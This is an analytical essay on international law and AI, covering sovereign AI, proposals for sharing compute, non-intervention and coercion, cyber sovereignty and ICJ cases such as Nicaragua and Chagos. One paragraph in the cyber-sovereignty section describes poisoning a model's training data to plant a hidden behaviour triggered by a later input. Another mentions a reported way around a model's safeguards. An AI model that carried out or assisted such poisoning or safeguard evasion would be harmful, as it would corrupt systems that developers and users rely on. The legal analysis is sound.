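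The objection takes another form with AI, since a government could use donated computing capacity to watch its citizens. Donors could reduce this risk by offering computing time directly to hospitals and universities, but a determined government could probably still divert some of it.

### The comparison with sovereign oil

In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare today's sale of "sovereign AI" with the history of foreign oil companies in the Middle East. Nvidia, for example, says every country should produce its own AI, and works with more than ten governments on the infrastructure. Aramco, when it was still an American company, described its business in Saudi Arabia in much the same language of partnership and national progress. In both cases, the host country supplies land and energy, and the foreign company supplies the expertise.

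The comparison is most useful for the period after countries gained formal control of their oil. In Iran, the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company had used complex royalty formulas to keep political questions about ownership out of negotiations. From the 1970s, new contracts gave producing countries much more authority on paper, but governments that could not examine a company's operations had little power over it. Local workers had often learned to operate a particular supplier's machines, while engineering and research stayed abroad.

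Yew and colleagues see a similar risk in Nvidia's software for building AI models. Developers can get the tools as open source, but commercial use requires a licence priced per Nvidia chip. A country could train thousands of engineers on such a system and still depend on one company. This risk is real, though a customer can switch suppliers more easily than Iran could replace the company that controlled its oilfields, at least while good alternatives exist.

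The comparison between oil and AI is weakest on the basis for a state's claim. Oil lay under the claimant's territory, so a foreign company had to ask for access, and the government could eventually take the wells. A frontier model normally belongs to a company in another country. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that oil companies came to obtain a resource, whereas AI companies offer to supply one. A government that nationalised a local data centre would get chips that lose much of their value within a few years, but not necessarily the model that ran on them, and the supplier could stop sending updates and spare parts. Permanent sovereignty still applies to the minerals and energy that AI uses, but only some poor states have enough of either to bargain with.

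Bedjaoui had already tried to extend the argument from resources in the ground to technology, which a heading in his book describes as "gisements intellectuels", or intellectual deposits, and as part of a common heritage of humanity. The idea has some force for AI, because developers train models on writing from all over the world and rely on cheap labour. Yew and colleagues cite hourly pay of $21.55 for German-language data work at the American company Scale AI, and $1.43 for work in Telugu, a language of southern India. These contributions support a moral claim to share the benefits, but they do not give any state the power to withhold the product, which made the claim to oil effective.

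On the other hand, AI can be easier to share than oil. Once one country burns a barrel of oil, no other country can use it, but a company can give away a copy of a model and keep using its own. The company may still lose customers by sharing, and the model may help criminals.

### Proposals for sharing AI

The most direct application of the 1974 demands would be a shared pool of compute. In 2024 an advisory body appointed by António Guterres proposed a global AI fund that would, among other things, provide computing time to researchers in countries without enough of their own. The fund could buy this time from existing data centres, so no country would need to build one. But computing time is scarce, and its suppliers could withdraw it.

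Without any treaty, open-weight models already give states more access than many technology contracts of the 1970s allowed, but states have no right to the next version. A treaty could require developers to publish each model after a fixed delay, or guarantee states paid access to closed models. Publication would be more valuable than paid access to a state that feared being cut off, but developers could not recall a published model that turned out to be dangerous.

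Technology transfer requires people who can adapt and repair AI systems. Yew and colleagues suggest measuring this transfer, and point to a score that Aramco introduced after its nationalisation, which rates suppliers on training, research and salaries in Saudi Arabia. An AI version would measure whether local engineers could change the model without the vendor's tools, or move it to another company's hardware. A government with enough business to offer could write such conditions into its own contracts without waiting for a worldwide code.

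The most ambitious demand would be for a share of AI revenue. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause" in 2020, under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's economic output. That threshold is now more than a trillion dollars a year, so a company could grow extremely rich without owing anything. The Law of the Sea Convention provides a precedent for an obligation between states. A coastal state that extracts oil from its continental shelf beyond 200 nautical miles must eventually contribute up to 7% of the production's value for distribution to other members. The United States never joined that convention, and would have even less reason to accept a similar levy on its AI companies.

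Control over national data looks most like the old claim to natural resources, because governments can regulate data collected on their territory. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has called data a kind of natural resource and said countries should not export it for others to refine and sell back to them. Iranians had made the same complaint about their oil. Huang has a commercial interest in this argument, since Nvidia sells the hardware that countries would use to process their data at home. A country's data usually gives it only modest bargaining power, because developers have already copied much of the public internet and can often do without any one country's records. Large sets of medical data or good recordings of a rare language may give it more, but the patients and speakers who supplied them may have different interests from their government.

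### What the UN has delivered

The General Assembly has adopted two resolutions that call for help with building AI capacity, one led by the United States in March 2024 and one led by China that July. Both passed by consensus, unlike the Charter of 1974, but they call for much less than it did. They encourage training, partnerships and technology transfer on voluntary or mutually agreed terms. Neither resolution provides chips or computing time, or obliges any government or company to pay.

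The clearest result by late 2026 is the scientific panel that the Assembly set up in August 2025. Its first report gives poor states better information than most could have gathered themselves. But two years after the resolutions on capacity, most countries still lacked the expertise to assess frontier models.

In 2024, governments asked Guterres for ways to finance AI capacity through voluntary contributions, and he responded with a plan for a global fund. In Delhi in February 2026, he set its target at $3 billion, which he described as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. That would pay for a good deal of training and computing time, but it would not be enough to compete with the leading AI developers. Because contributions are voluntary, a poor state has no legal claim to any of the money.

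## Non-intervention and pressure from technologically superior states

International law limits how a state with advanced AI may use its advantage against others, though it does not oblige that state to share the technology. Below the level of armed force, the main limit is non-intervention, the rule that no state may coerce another in matters the other is entitled to decide freely. No government disputes this rule, but governments disagree about what counts as coercion, and a state with advanced AI could apply many kinds of pressure without clearly breaking the rule.

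### The two elements of unlawful intervention

In paragraph 205 of its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice gave the rule against intervention two elements. The interference must concern something that the victim state is "permitted, by the principle of State sovereignty, to decide freely", such as its political system or foreign policy. It must also be coercive, since the court called coercion "the very essence" of prohibited intervention. The court found that the United States had intervened in Nicaragua by funding, arming and training the Contra rebels. It held that the funding alone was intervention, though not a use of force.

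The rule against intervention protects only the choices a state is legally free to make. Milanovic (2023), in *Revisiting Coercion as an Element of Prohibited Intervention in International Law*, concludes that pressing a state to obey the law is not intervention, however coercive the pressure. Two cases of "hostage diplomacy" illustrate the distinction. China detained two Canadians after Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, an executive of Huawei, at the request of the United States. Canada was free to decide whether to extradite her, so China was interfering with a free choice. Iran detained two British-Iranians to make Britain pay a £400 million debt that Britain admitted it owed. Britain had no right to withhold the money, so Iran did not interfere with a free choice, although it did violate the prisoners' human rights.

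Coercion is the harder element because the court never defined it. States agree that force, threats of force and support for armed rebels are coercive and that ordinary persuasion is not, but they agree on little in between. *The Development of the Principle of Non-Intervention in International Jurisprudence* (Budzianowska, 2025) finds that later judgments have not supplied a general test either. In 2025 the International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, published Mingashang's proposal to study the rule, *The principle of non-intervention in international law*. The proposal says that lawyers and diplomats generally recognise the principle in spirit but remain deeply divided over its scope, and that state practice is contradictory.

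### Extortion and control

Milanovic attributes much of the confusion to the use of one word, coercion, for two different things, which he calls extortion and control.

Extortion starts with a demand about something the victim state has the right to decide freely. The coercing state threatens harm if the victim refuses, and may then inflict it. In 2017 Saudi Arabia and its allies cut air and trade links with Qatar and presented thirteen demands, including the closure of the broadcaster Al Jazeera and of a Turkish military base. Qatar refused, and the coercing states eventually gave up. Milanovic counts this failed attempt as coercion, because a rule that required coercion to succeed would protect only the states that gave in.

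The coercing state must intend to change the victim's behaviour, but it need not intend to carry out the threat, so a bluff can be coercive. The victim always knows about extortion, since a threat cannot influence a state that is unaware of it.

Views differ on how serious the harm must be to count as coercion. A narrow view limits coercion to force and a few other acts that states have specifically condemned, such as funding rebels. A broader view adds any harm that would breach a legal obligation to the victim. Milanovic would also include severe harm that is otherwise lawful, by analogy with blackmail. It is legal to tell someone's spouse about an affair, and legal to ask the person having the affair for money, but in many countries it is a crime to threaten to tell the spouse unless that person pays.

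A threat's severity depends on the victim's situation, so a threat that the United States could ignore might overwhelm San Marino. The same rule would apply to both countries but give more protection to the one with fewer alternatives.

A state can coerce another through control without making any demand. It takes a decision out of the victim's hands, for example by funding rebels who seize part of the victim's territory or by secretly changing the result of an election. The victim does not have to know about the coercion, because election fraud of this kind works best when nobody notices it, and it would make little sense for the law to excuse the most successful operations.

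The law is unsettled on whether control must be intentional to count as intervention. For example, malware that one state puts into another's military network might accidentally spread to the election commission and disrupt a vote. New Zealand and Germany hold that intervention must be intentional, so in their view this accident would not qualify, though it might violate another rule. Milanovic thinks an intent requirement helps to keep the rule from becoming too broad. Without one, a state whose air pollution forced its neighbour to pay for protective measures might be intervening unlawfully. The loss of control must be serious, and hacking one voting machine is less serious than altering the national count. A serious attempt can be unlawful even if the victim stops it in time.

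### Disabling an election system

A cyber operation that deliberately shuts down an election system is unlawful intervention under the control model, because it prevents a state from choosing its government. The operation would also be extortion if the attacker first threatened to shut the system down unless the victim changed a policy.

States come closest to agreement on interference with another country's ability to hold an election. In 2021 the United States called this "a clear violation of the rule of non-intervention", and Canada and Finland have published similar positions. When Milanovic reviewed such statements in 2023, no state had dissented, though most had not published a position. The remaining disagreements concern accidental disruption and small-scale tampering.

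AI does not change this verdict, but cheap hacking with open-weight models puts such operations within reach of more governments.

### An AI-run influence campaign

A government could instead try to influence voters without tampering with the voting system. AI models can operate thousands of false accounts and adapt their arguments to each reader. This would not be extortion, because the government running the campaign demands nothing from the target government.

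Propaganda only partly fits the idea of coercion as control. People who read it can still vote as they wish, and governments have long broadcast their views to foreign audiences. The case for calling it coercion is stronger when it deceives people, especially if false messages about polling dates or places prevent them from voting. New Zealand says a prolonged disinformation campaign may qualify as coercion if it significantly undermines a country's public health efforts in a pandemic. Poland includes large campaigns that cause civil unrest. These examples involve visible harm beyond a change of opinion, and many states have not said whether they accept them.

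The effect of an influence campaign is also hard to measure. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence files described a coordinated TikTok campaign that had helped the leading candidate. Nobody could say reliably how many votes the campaign had changed. If a foreign government had run it, a lawyer would have struggled to show that Romania had lost control of its choice of president.

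Most AI-run persuasion is therefore probably not intervention under current law, even when it is dishonest. It becomes unlawful when it deliberately stops a large number of people from voting or stirs up violence. Persuasion with less serious effects may also be unlawful, but states have not agreed on the threshold.

### A threat to cut off AI unless a law changes

Suppose a powerful state threatens to cut off another state's access to AI models and cloud services unless that state repeals a data law. This has the structure of extortion because the powerful state demands a change in domestic legislation, threatens harm, and obviously intends to change the target's decision.

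On 25 August 2025, President Donald Trump similarly threatened countries with tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports if they kept digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. That June, Canada had dropped its digital services tax two days after he broke off trade talks over it.

Whether such a threat is unlawful depends on the test for harm. On the narrow view it is lawful, because it involves neither force nor support for rebels. If coercion requires a breach of obligation, the threat is unlawful only if the cut-off would breach one, for example by breaking a trade commitment or violating the rights of patients whose hospital lost its systems. Under Milanovic's severity test, the threat would be prohibited if the services were important enough. The systems that run hospitals and collect taxes probably would be, but an office chatbot would not.

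The severity test seems the best of the three, since a government has very little freedom to refuse a demand if refusing would stop its hospitals from working. But the test is not settled law, and an AI power could cite the Nicaragua judgment in its defence. It might also argue that the disputed data law violated a trade agreement. If the law did, then on Milanovic's reading the target had no free choice for the non-intervention rule to protect.

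Other forms of pressure are easier to defend. In August 2026 Reuters obtained a draft American letter warning 35 countries that they could not belong to both Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, and rival initiatives with conflicting expectations. The draft, as quoted in Michael West Media's *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race with China*, includes the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing". Kazakhstan had joined both the American group and a Chinese one, which alarmed Washington, according to Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026).

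A country's choice of partners is a matter of foreign policy, so the letter would interfere with a decision that states are entitled to make freely. But the threatened harm was exclusion from a non-binding group that offers access to joint investments. Members of a group can normally set conditions for belonging to it, and exclusion from this one seems well below any sensible threshold of severity. Reuters could not establish when Washington would send the letter or whether the wording might change first.

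Lobbying is not coercion unless a threat accompanies it. Burbidge (2026) describes a State Department cable from February that directed American diplomats to argue against foreign data-sovereignty laws. If the diplomats only argued, this was persuasion, even though their country supplies most of the world's AI services.

### Export controls with no demand attached

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials feared that a reported way around Fable's safeguards created serious cybersecurity risks. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone, and the government later reversed the order. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) describes the order as the first use of export controls to withdraw a working AI model from the market.

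The order affected close allies as much as rivals. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026) notes that Anthropic had given 200 institutions in 15 countries access to an earlier model to test for vulnerabilities. Some governments therefore had reason to see such models as part of their defences.

Even so, the order was not intervention. It contained no demands on other governments, so it was not extortion. Its apparent purpose was to contain a security risk, and although other states lost a useful tool, they kept control of their own policies.

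American chip controls against China are a harder case because their express purpose is to hamper China's ability to develop and produce advanced chips. Milanovic leaves open whether this could be coercion through control. It probably is not, because the United States is refusing to help China rather than taking away something it already has, and China remains free to build its own industry and has been doing so. China has argued that the controls break World Trade Organization rules, which is a separate question.

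However, the distinction between a control and a threat may not last. Radar Digital's *US restricts remote access to AI chips and data centers* reported in November 2026 that the United States would require licences for some remote use of computing capacity and was extending chip controls to five countries, including Brazil. A government that grants licences one at a time can easily start asking for something in return. Carnegie Endowment (2026) also suggests that by leaving Chinese companies' access to American cloud services unregulated, the United States keeps the option of using that access against them later.

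### Plain dependence on a foreign supplier

A state that runs its government on another country's AI is vulnerable, but this dependence alone is not coercion. Both models of coercion require an act by the coercing state, and being the only good supplier or having a law that would permit a cut-off is not such an act.

Dependence can change a state's behaviour without any threat. A government may drop a bill because its officials worry about how Washington or Beijing might react. The rule on non-intervention does not cover this, since no foreign government has done anything, even though a threat might have had the same result.

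The rule also protects only states. In 2025, after the United States sanctioned the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, he reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email. The court is an international organisation, so it could not claim a state's right to non-intervention. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. According to a Lawfare analysis, the EU had itself complained about this kind of power. India could have invoked the rule only by showing that the sanctions on Nayara were a way of coercing the Indian government.

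European officials are trying to reduce their dependence. In June 2026, the European Commission proposed a law that would sort cloud and AI services into four levels by how well they resist foreign interference, and require government agencies to use the higher levels for sensitive work. Chavez doubts this will be enough, because a European-owned service may still need American chips, models and updates. The United States has promised the United Arab Emirates continued access to chips as long as it meets agreed security terms. Officials call this promise "ironclad", although it is not a law.

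### Is economic pressure lawful?

Threats to withhold technology fall under an older dispute about whether economic pressure can breach the principle of non-intervention. Before and during the Contra war, the United States stopped aid to Nicaragua, cut the quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90% and imposed a trade embargo. The International Court of Justice said it was "unable to regard such action on the economic plane" as a breach of non-intervention, but gave no reasons.

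Developing states have long held that such measures can be unlawful. Under the Friendly Relations Declaration of 1970, which Western states also accepted, no state may use economic or political measures to coerce another into giving up the exercise of its sovereign rights. Since then, developing states have repeatedly used their majority in the General Assembly to condemn what they call unilateral coercive measures.

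Western governments have mostly voted against those resolutions and continued to impose sanctions, which they regard as lawful. This consistent practice makes it hard to show that customary law forbids economic pressure. In the Texaco case, the arbitrator discounted the General Assembly's vote on nationalisation for a similar reason. Even the Assembly's resolutions against the American embargo on Cuba do not call it intervention. The one adopted in June 2021, by 184 votes to 2, objected mainly to the embargo's effect on trade between Cuba and third countries.

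Milanovic thinks Western governments have a reason to deny that sanctions are coercive. The rule on non-intervention allows no exceptions, so if sanctions counted as coercion, those against Russia for invading Ukraine might seem unlawful. He argues that the rule protects only choices a state is legally free to make, and Russia has no right to invade Ukraine. On this view, Western governments could admit that their sanctions are coercive and still defend the ones that enforce the law.

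The obvious difficulty is that each state would judge for itself whether its target had broken the law. Milanovic replies that a state does so at its own risk, because it will be responsible if it is wrong. This answer is reasonable when a court can hear the case, but much less reassuring for a small state facing a great power that has not accepted any court's jurisdiction.

Western opinion on economic coercion has begun to shift now that Western countries are targets. In 2023 the European Union, with both China and the United States in mind, adopted a regulation that lets it respond to economic coercion by other countries, including with measures that would otherwise break its obligations. China has since used its near-monopolies in some critical minerals to retaliate in its tariff war with the United States, as Stanciuc notes. A draft of the regulation described coercion through trade or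 investment restrictions as unlawful once it becomes serious enough. Developing states made the same argument about their own dependence for decades, with much less success.

In the International Law Commission's proposal, Mingashang describes related pressure from lenders and multinational companies, which sometimes attach conditions to their money that redirect a country's policies. He regards some of these conditions as veiled coercion. A similar argument might apply to an AI supplier's terms of service, though a condition that a government accepts in exchange for a benefit is harder to challenge than a threat to withdraw something it already relies on.

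### Does hacking alone violate sovereignty?

An operation that does not coerce a state may still violate its sovereignty. In 1946, after mines damaged two British ships in Albanian waters, the British navy swept the area for mines without Albania's permission. Britain said it was collecting evidence. The sweep did not coerce Albania, but three years later, in the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held that it violated Albania's sovereignty.

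Is breaking into a foreign computer like sailing into foreign waters? Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, finds three main answers:

- The African Union, which represents 55 states, and France regard any unauthorised access to a country's computer systems as a violation of its sovereignty. Austria took a similar position in 2024 and extended it to industrial espionage.
- Most Western states, and Japan, require some effect, such as physical damage, a loss of function or interference with government work.
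- Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace, and relies on a broad reading of non-intervention instead. The United States has avoided a clear position.

The choice matters for AI because a spy can copy a frontier model's weights, an extremely valuable asset, without damaging anything or forcing any government to change its policy. The African Union would call this unlawful, while most Western states would have difficulty doing so.

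Poisoning a model's training data raises a similar problem. An attacker plants examples that teach the model a hidden behaviour, which may not appear until a particular input triggers it months later. Researchers have shown that poisoning parts of the datasets behind major models could have cost as little as $60. The victim might argue that the model was impaired from the start, but could not easily show this before the behaviour appeared.

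Kurosaki attributes the positions largely to states' interests. States with strong intelligence agencies want freedom to enter foreign networks, while states that are mostly victims want protection. But the leading AI powers now have models and training data of their own to protect. The United States has called the security of model weights a national security matter, yet its reluctance to recognise a sovereignty rule leaves it without a clear basis for calling the theft of weights unlawful under international law.

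Kurosaki expects this to push the law towards prohibiting all unauthorised access. The number of states supporting a strict rule makes the prediction plausible, but the United States and the United Kingdom may decide that they value their own spying more than the legal protection. Russia and China also invoke sovereignty while facing accusations of extensive hacking. Because they deny the accusations, any hacking they do causes little damage to the rule. A customary rule weakens more when a state claims a right to break it than when a state breaks it and denies doing so.

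A strict rule would suit weak states because they would only have to prove that a foreign state had entered their systems, not that it had caused a particular harm or intended to coerce them.

### The right to respond

A state that suffers an unlawful act may take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break its own obligations to the wrongdoer, such as suspending a trade concession. Countermeasures must be proportionate, must aim to restore compliance and must not involve force. If the original act was lawful, the victim is limited to retorsion, or unfriendly but lawful steps such as expelling diplomats. A plea of necessity may also be available, but only against a grave and imminent danger. The arguments over coercion and sovereignty matter in practice partly because they affect which of these responses a state may use.

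Tuvalu has the same legal right as the United States to take countermeasures, but it may lack the capacities needed to use that right. Its government would first have to notice the unlawful act, and unlike an open threat, a poisoned model or an altered voter database can go undetected for years.

The victim state would then have to show who was responsible. Attribution, the legal step of treating someone's conduct as the conduct of a state, requires more than tracing an attack to a foreign server, since criminals may have rented it. A few governments and technology companies hold much of the best evidence. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice allowed a victim state to rely more freely on inference when another state's control over its own territory prevents direct proof. That helps in court, but a government deciding whether to retaliate must still identify the right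 state, because a countermeasure against an innocent state is itself unlawful.

Albania went through these steps in 2022, after a cyberattack shut down its online public services in July. Microsoft and American investigators helped trace the attack to Iran, and in September Albania broke off diplomatic relations. Albania is a NATO member and had powerful allies to help it. Breaking off relations was also an act of retorsion, which does not require a state to prove a breach.

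Finally, a weak state needs something of value to withhold. Tuvalu could suspend its obligations to the United States, but this might barely affect the United States, and Tuvalu might lose more than it gained. Iran's law allowing suits against the United States has the same weakness.

Allies could make up for some of this weakness if international law let them take countermeasures on a victim's behalf. Estonia, which suffered a major wave of cyberattacks in 2007, endorsed this idea in 2019. France rejected it the same year, and the question remains open. Such a right would most benefit small states with capable allies. It would also give powerful states a new justification for breaking their own obligations, since they could claim to be acting for a smaller partner.

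## How weak states use courts and assemblies against great powers

A state too weak to retaliate against a great power may still be able to sue it, or outvote it in the UN General Assembly. But a lawsuit needs some basis for jurisdiction, and the Assembly can compel very little.

### Routes into the International Court of Justice

Under Article 36(2) of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, a state can declare in advance that any other state with a similar declaration may sue it. Iceland made such a declaration in February 2026, bringing the total to 75 states, according to the American Society of International Law's *International Law in Brief*. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council among them. The Soviet Union never made a declaration, and the People's Republic of China disowned the previous government's declaration in 1972. France withdrew its declaration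 in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had sued it over nuclear tests in the Pacific, and the United States withdrew its own in the 1980s.

A declaration can contain exceptions. Britain excludes disputes with current and former members of the Commonwealth, and since 2023 Canada has required six months' notice of any claim. Canada can also amend its declaration with immediate effect, so it could use those six months to exclude the claim. *Compulsory in Name Only* (Penny, 2026) calls this an effective withdrawal.

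Many treaties contain a clause that lets one party take another to the court over disputes about the treaty. *Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals* (Vermeer and Akande, 2019) finds that such clauses now play a greater role than general declarations. Each clause exposes a government only to claims on the treaty's subject, but the government can still come to regret it. In 2018 Iran used a 1955 friendship treaty to sue the United States over renewed sanctions. The court ordered the United States, which announced the same day that it would end the treaty, to exempt humanitarian goods from the sanctions.

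An advisory opinion avoids the problem of consent. The General Assembly can vote to ask the court any legal question, and no state can block the request by refusing to take part, because there is no defendant. The opinion is not binding, though the rules it interprets may be. The court can decline to answer if doing so would settle a dispute between two states without the consent of one of them. Its predecessor declined on this ground in 1923, in a dispute between Finland and Soviet Russia, but the present court never has.

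In *Introduction from the Podium*, Alain Pellet, one of Nicaragua's lawyers, argues that weak states have the most to gain from compulsory jurisdiction because it stops strong states from interpreting the law as they please. Great powers opposed it when states set up the first world court after the First World War, and again in 1945. Pellet admits that weak states, when sued, try just as hard to escape the court's jurisdiction.

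### Nicaragua v. United States

In early 1984, CIA operatives in speedboats mined Nicaragua's harbours as part of the American campaign to support the Contra rebels. Mines exploded beside vessels ranging from fishing boats to a Soviet oil tanker. The History News Network's *Letting the World Scream* recounts that even Barry Goldwater, a conservative Republican senator, called the mining a violation of international law.

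Expecting a lawsuit from Nicaragua, the United States announced on 6 April 1984 that its 1946 declaration accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice would not cover disputes with Central American states for the next two years. Nicaragua filed its case three days later. The United States had promised in the declaration to give six months' notice before terminating it, and the court held the country to that promise.

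Nicaragua's own 1929 declaration was also open to challenge, because the country had apparently never finished ratifying the earlier court's statute. In November 1984 the judges ruled that the declaration was valid anyway, and they found a second basis for jurisdiction in a 1956 friendship treaty between the two countries. In May they had ordered the United States to stop blocking Nicaragua's ports, and the American judge had joined that part of the order.

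On 18 January 1985 the United States announced that it would take no further part in Nicaragua's case against it at the International Court of Justice. Its lawyers had argued that the matter belonged, if anywhere, in the Security Council, where the United States had a veto. A state cannot end a case by staying away, however, so the judges still had to satisfy themselves that Nicaragua's claims were well founded, and in September they heard five witnesses. In October the United States gave notice that it was ending its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction.

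On 27 June 1986, the International Court of Justice rejected the American argument of collective self-defence, according to its overview of the case, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*. The judges found that the United States had used force against Nicaragua, intervened in its affairs, infringed its sovereignty and interrupted peaceful commerce, and that it had to stop at once and pay reparation. But they did not hold it responsible for everything the Contras did, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States controlled the particular operations.

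Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, a state that wins a case can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua was the first to do so. On 28 October eleven members, including China, voted for a draft calling for full and immediate compliance. Britain, France and Thailand abstained, and the United States vetoed it, as it had vetoed a similar draft in July.

The American ambassador, Vernon Walters, complained that states were denouncing the United States for rejecting a jurisdiction they did not accept themselves. This was true of China and the Soviet Union, but not of Denmark, which had accepted the jurisdiction without reservations and voted for the draft. Britain said it did not challenge the draft on legal grounds and abstained because Nicaragua had "largely brought its troubles upon itself", according to the UN Security Council's meeting record.

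Six days later the Assembly adopted the same text by 94 votes to 3, with 47 abstentions. Only El Salvador and Israel joined the United States in voting against it. According to the UN General Assembly's record of the debate, Mexico argued that if permanent members could veto calls to comply with judgments against them, they were not really subject to the court. Mexico was right about enforcement, but the United States still legally owed Nicaragua reparations, and in March 1988 Nicaragua filed a claim for more than $11 billion.

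The judges never fixed the amount of reparations the United States owed Nicaragua. In 1990 Nicaraguans voted out the Sandinistas and elected Violeta Chamorro, whom Washington much preferred. President George H. W. Bush offered her government more than $500 million in aid over two years. On 12 September 1991 Nicaragua told the court it was dropping the case, citing agreements with the United States on economic development. On 25 September the United States welcomed Nicaragua's decision and waived $259.5 million of Nicaraguan debt. The court removed the case from its list the next day.

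### What Nicaragua gained

The international lawyer T. D. Gill, whom Pellet quotes, identified five aims behind the lawsuit. Nicaragua wanted to win over world opinion, turn Congress against funding the Contras, end congressional authorisation for covert CIA attacks, isolate the United States diplomatically, and strengthen its position in later negotiations.

The Assembly vote suggests that Nicaragua had some success in winning over world opinion and isolating Washington, since American allies such as Canada, Australia and the Netherlands voted for compliance. It is more doubtful that the case swayed Congress. The House of Representatives refused a request for Contra aid on 25 May 1984, two weeks after the court's interim order, and no official military aid followed for about two years. But the Senate had voted against funding the mining in April, before the order, so the mining itself probably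 did more than the order to change minds. The White House illegally kept the Contras supplied in the meantime. The House approved new aid two days before the final judgment, when the result was easy to predict.

Nicaragua's agent at the court, Carlos Argüello, was too generous in maintaining that the United States had finally complied by reaching a settlement, as is Pellet, who largely agrees with him. The debt relief came to less than 3% of the claim, and the State Department repeated in its letter that the court had never had jurisdiction. The United States was also helping a friendly new government that it would probably have helped anyway. But in the same letter the department mentioned Nicaragua's renunciation of the claim as part of the agreement, which suggests the claim was worth something in the negotiations.

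The judgment's effect on the law lasted longer, and lawyers still start from it when they discuss intervention, force and the control of armed groups. The judgment also made the court more attractive to small states, many of which had lost confidence in it after it dismissed a case against South Africa over Namibia in 1966. The court had received 68 cases before Nicaragua's and had 166 on its list by March 2017. Pellet attributes much of this growth to Nicaragua's case and a border case between Burkina Faso and Mali.

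### Three later cases

The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, filed applications at the International Court of Justice in April 2014 against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's general jurisdiction, so the other six could ignore the applications.

Britain detached the Chagos Archipelago from its colony of Mauritius in 1965, three years before independence, and later removed the inhabitants to make room for an American base on the largest island, Diego Garcia. Mauritius wanted the islands back but could not sue Britain at the International Court of Justice, because Britain does not accept the court's jurisdiction over disputes with Commonwealth countries. Mauritius instead persuaded the UN General Assembly to ask the court for an advisory opinion.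 Vanuatu later did the same on climate change, an idea that law students in the Pacific proposed in 2019.

| Case | Route | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear disarmament | General acceptance by the Marshall Islands, Britain, India and Pakistan | Dismissal on 5 October 2016, by 9 votes to 7 for India and Pakistan, and by the president's casting vote after an 8–8 tie for Britain |
| Chagos | Assembly request in June 2017, by 94 votes to 15 with 65 abstentions | Opinion of 25 February 2019, by 13 votes to 1, that Britain must end its administration as rapidly as possible |
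| Climate change | Assembly request in March 2023, by consensus | Unanimous opinion of 23 July 2025 that states must prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a breach can lead to a duty of reparation |

The first case left the law slightly worse for weak states. The majority found that no legal dispute existed, because the three governments could not have known that the Marshall Islands opposed their conduct. A small state must now make its objection clear before it sues, which gives the other side time to change its declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction. Four months after the dismissal, Britain changed its declaration to exclude claims about nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty also take part in the case.

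The two advisory opinions influenced the law more than their non-binding status suggests. In 2021 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea had to decide whether Mauritius could negotiate a sea boundary with the Maldives around Chagos, and it treated Mauritian sovereignty as settled by the 2019 opinion. In the climate hearings, the United States, China and other large emitters argued that the climate treaties already set out states' duties. The judges held that customary law also applies, so a government that leaves a treaty still has obligations.

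Damage to reputation is harder to measure. In May 2019 the Assembly voted 116 to 6, with 56 abstentions, that Britain should leave Chagos within six months. Most of Britain's European partners abstained instead of voting with Britain, which ignored the deadline. The disarmament case embarrassed the nuclear powers very little, since they could say they had won.

Changes in the great powers' conduct are even harder to find. In 2021 Britain raised the ceiling on its nuclear stockpile from 225 warheads to 260. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in January 2026, six months after the climate opinion.

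Chagos is the partial exception. Britain opened negotiations with Mauritius in 2022 and signed a treaty in May 2025 that would transfer sovereignty but leave Britain in control of Diego Garcia for 99 years, at an average cost of about £101 million a year. The treaty has since stalled. The United States backed it at first, but Melley (2026), in *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos*, reports that President Trump called it a "terrible deal" and that the British defence secretary said it could not go ahead without American support. The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) links the American reversal to quarrels over Greenland and to Britain's refusal to let American forces use Diego Garcia for offensive operations against Iran.

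In November 2026 the prime ministers of Mauritius and the UK agreed to draw up a shared plan for the Chagos Islands by the end of the year, according to The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026). Britain still administers the islands more than seven years after the opinion, while Mauritius maintains that they have always been part of its territory.

### The General Assembly's votes on AI

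Most General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, but a majority can make binding decisions about the UN's budget, appointments and internal bodies. The Assembly's record on AI reflects this difference.

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Assembly's first resolution on them, in December 2023, passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The United States voted for it, China abstained, and Russia and India voted against. A second resolution, a year later, passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and set up consultations in New York open to every member. The third, in December 2025, passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, and this time the United States voted against. The resolutions have kept the subject on the agenda and given states outside the main arms-control talks a chance to speak, but none prohibits any weapon.

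The Assembly achieved something more definite when it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus on 26 August 2025. It limited both to non-military uses. In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's 40 proposed members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence* reports that China and Russia voted in favour.

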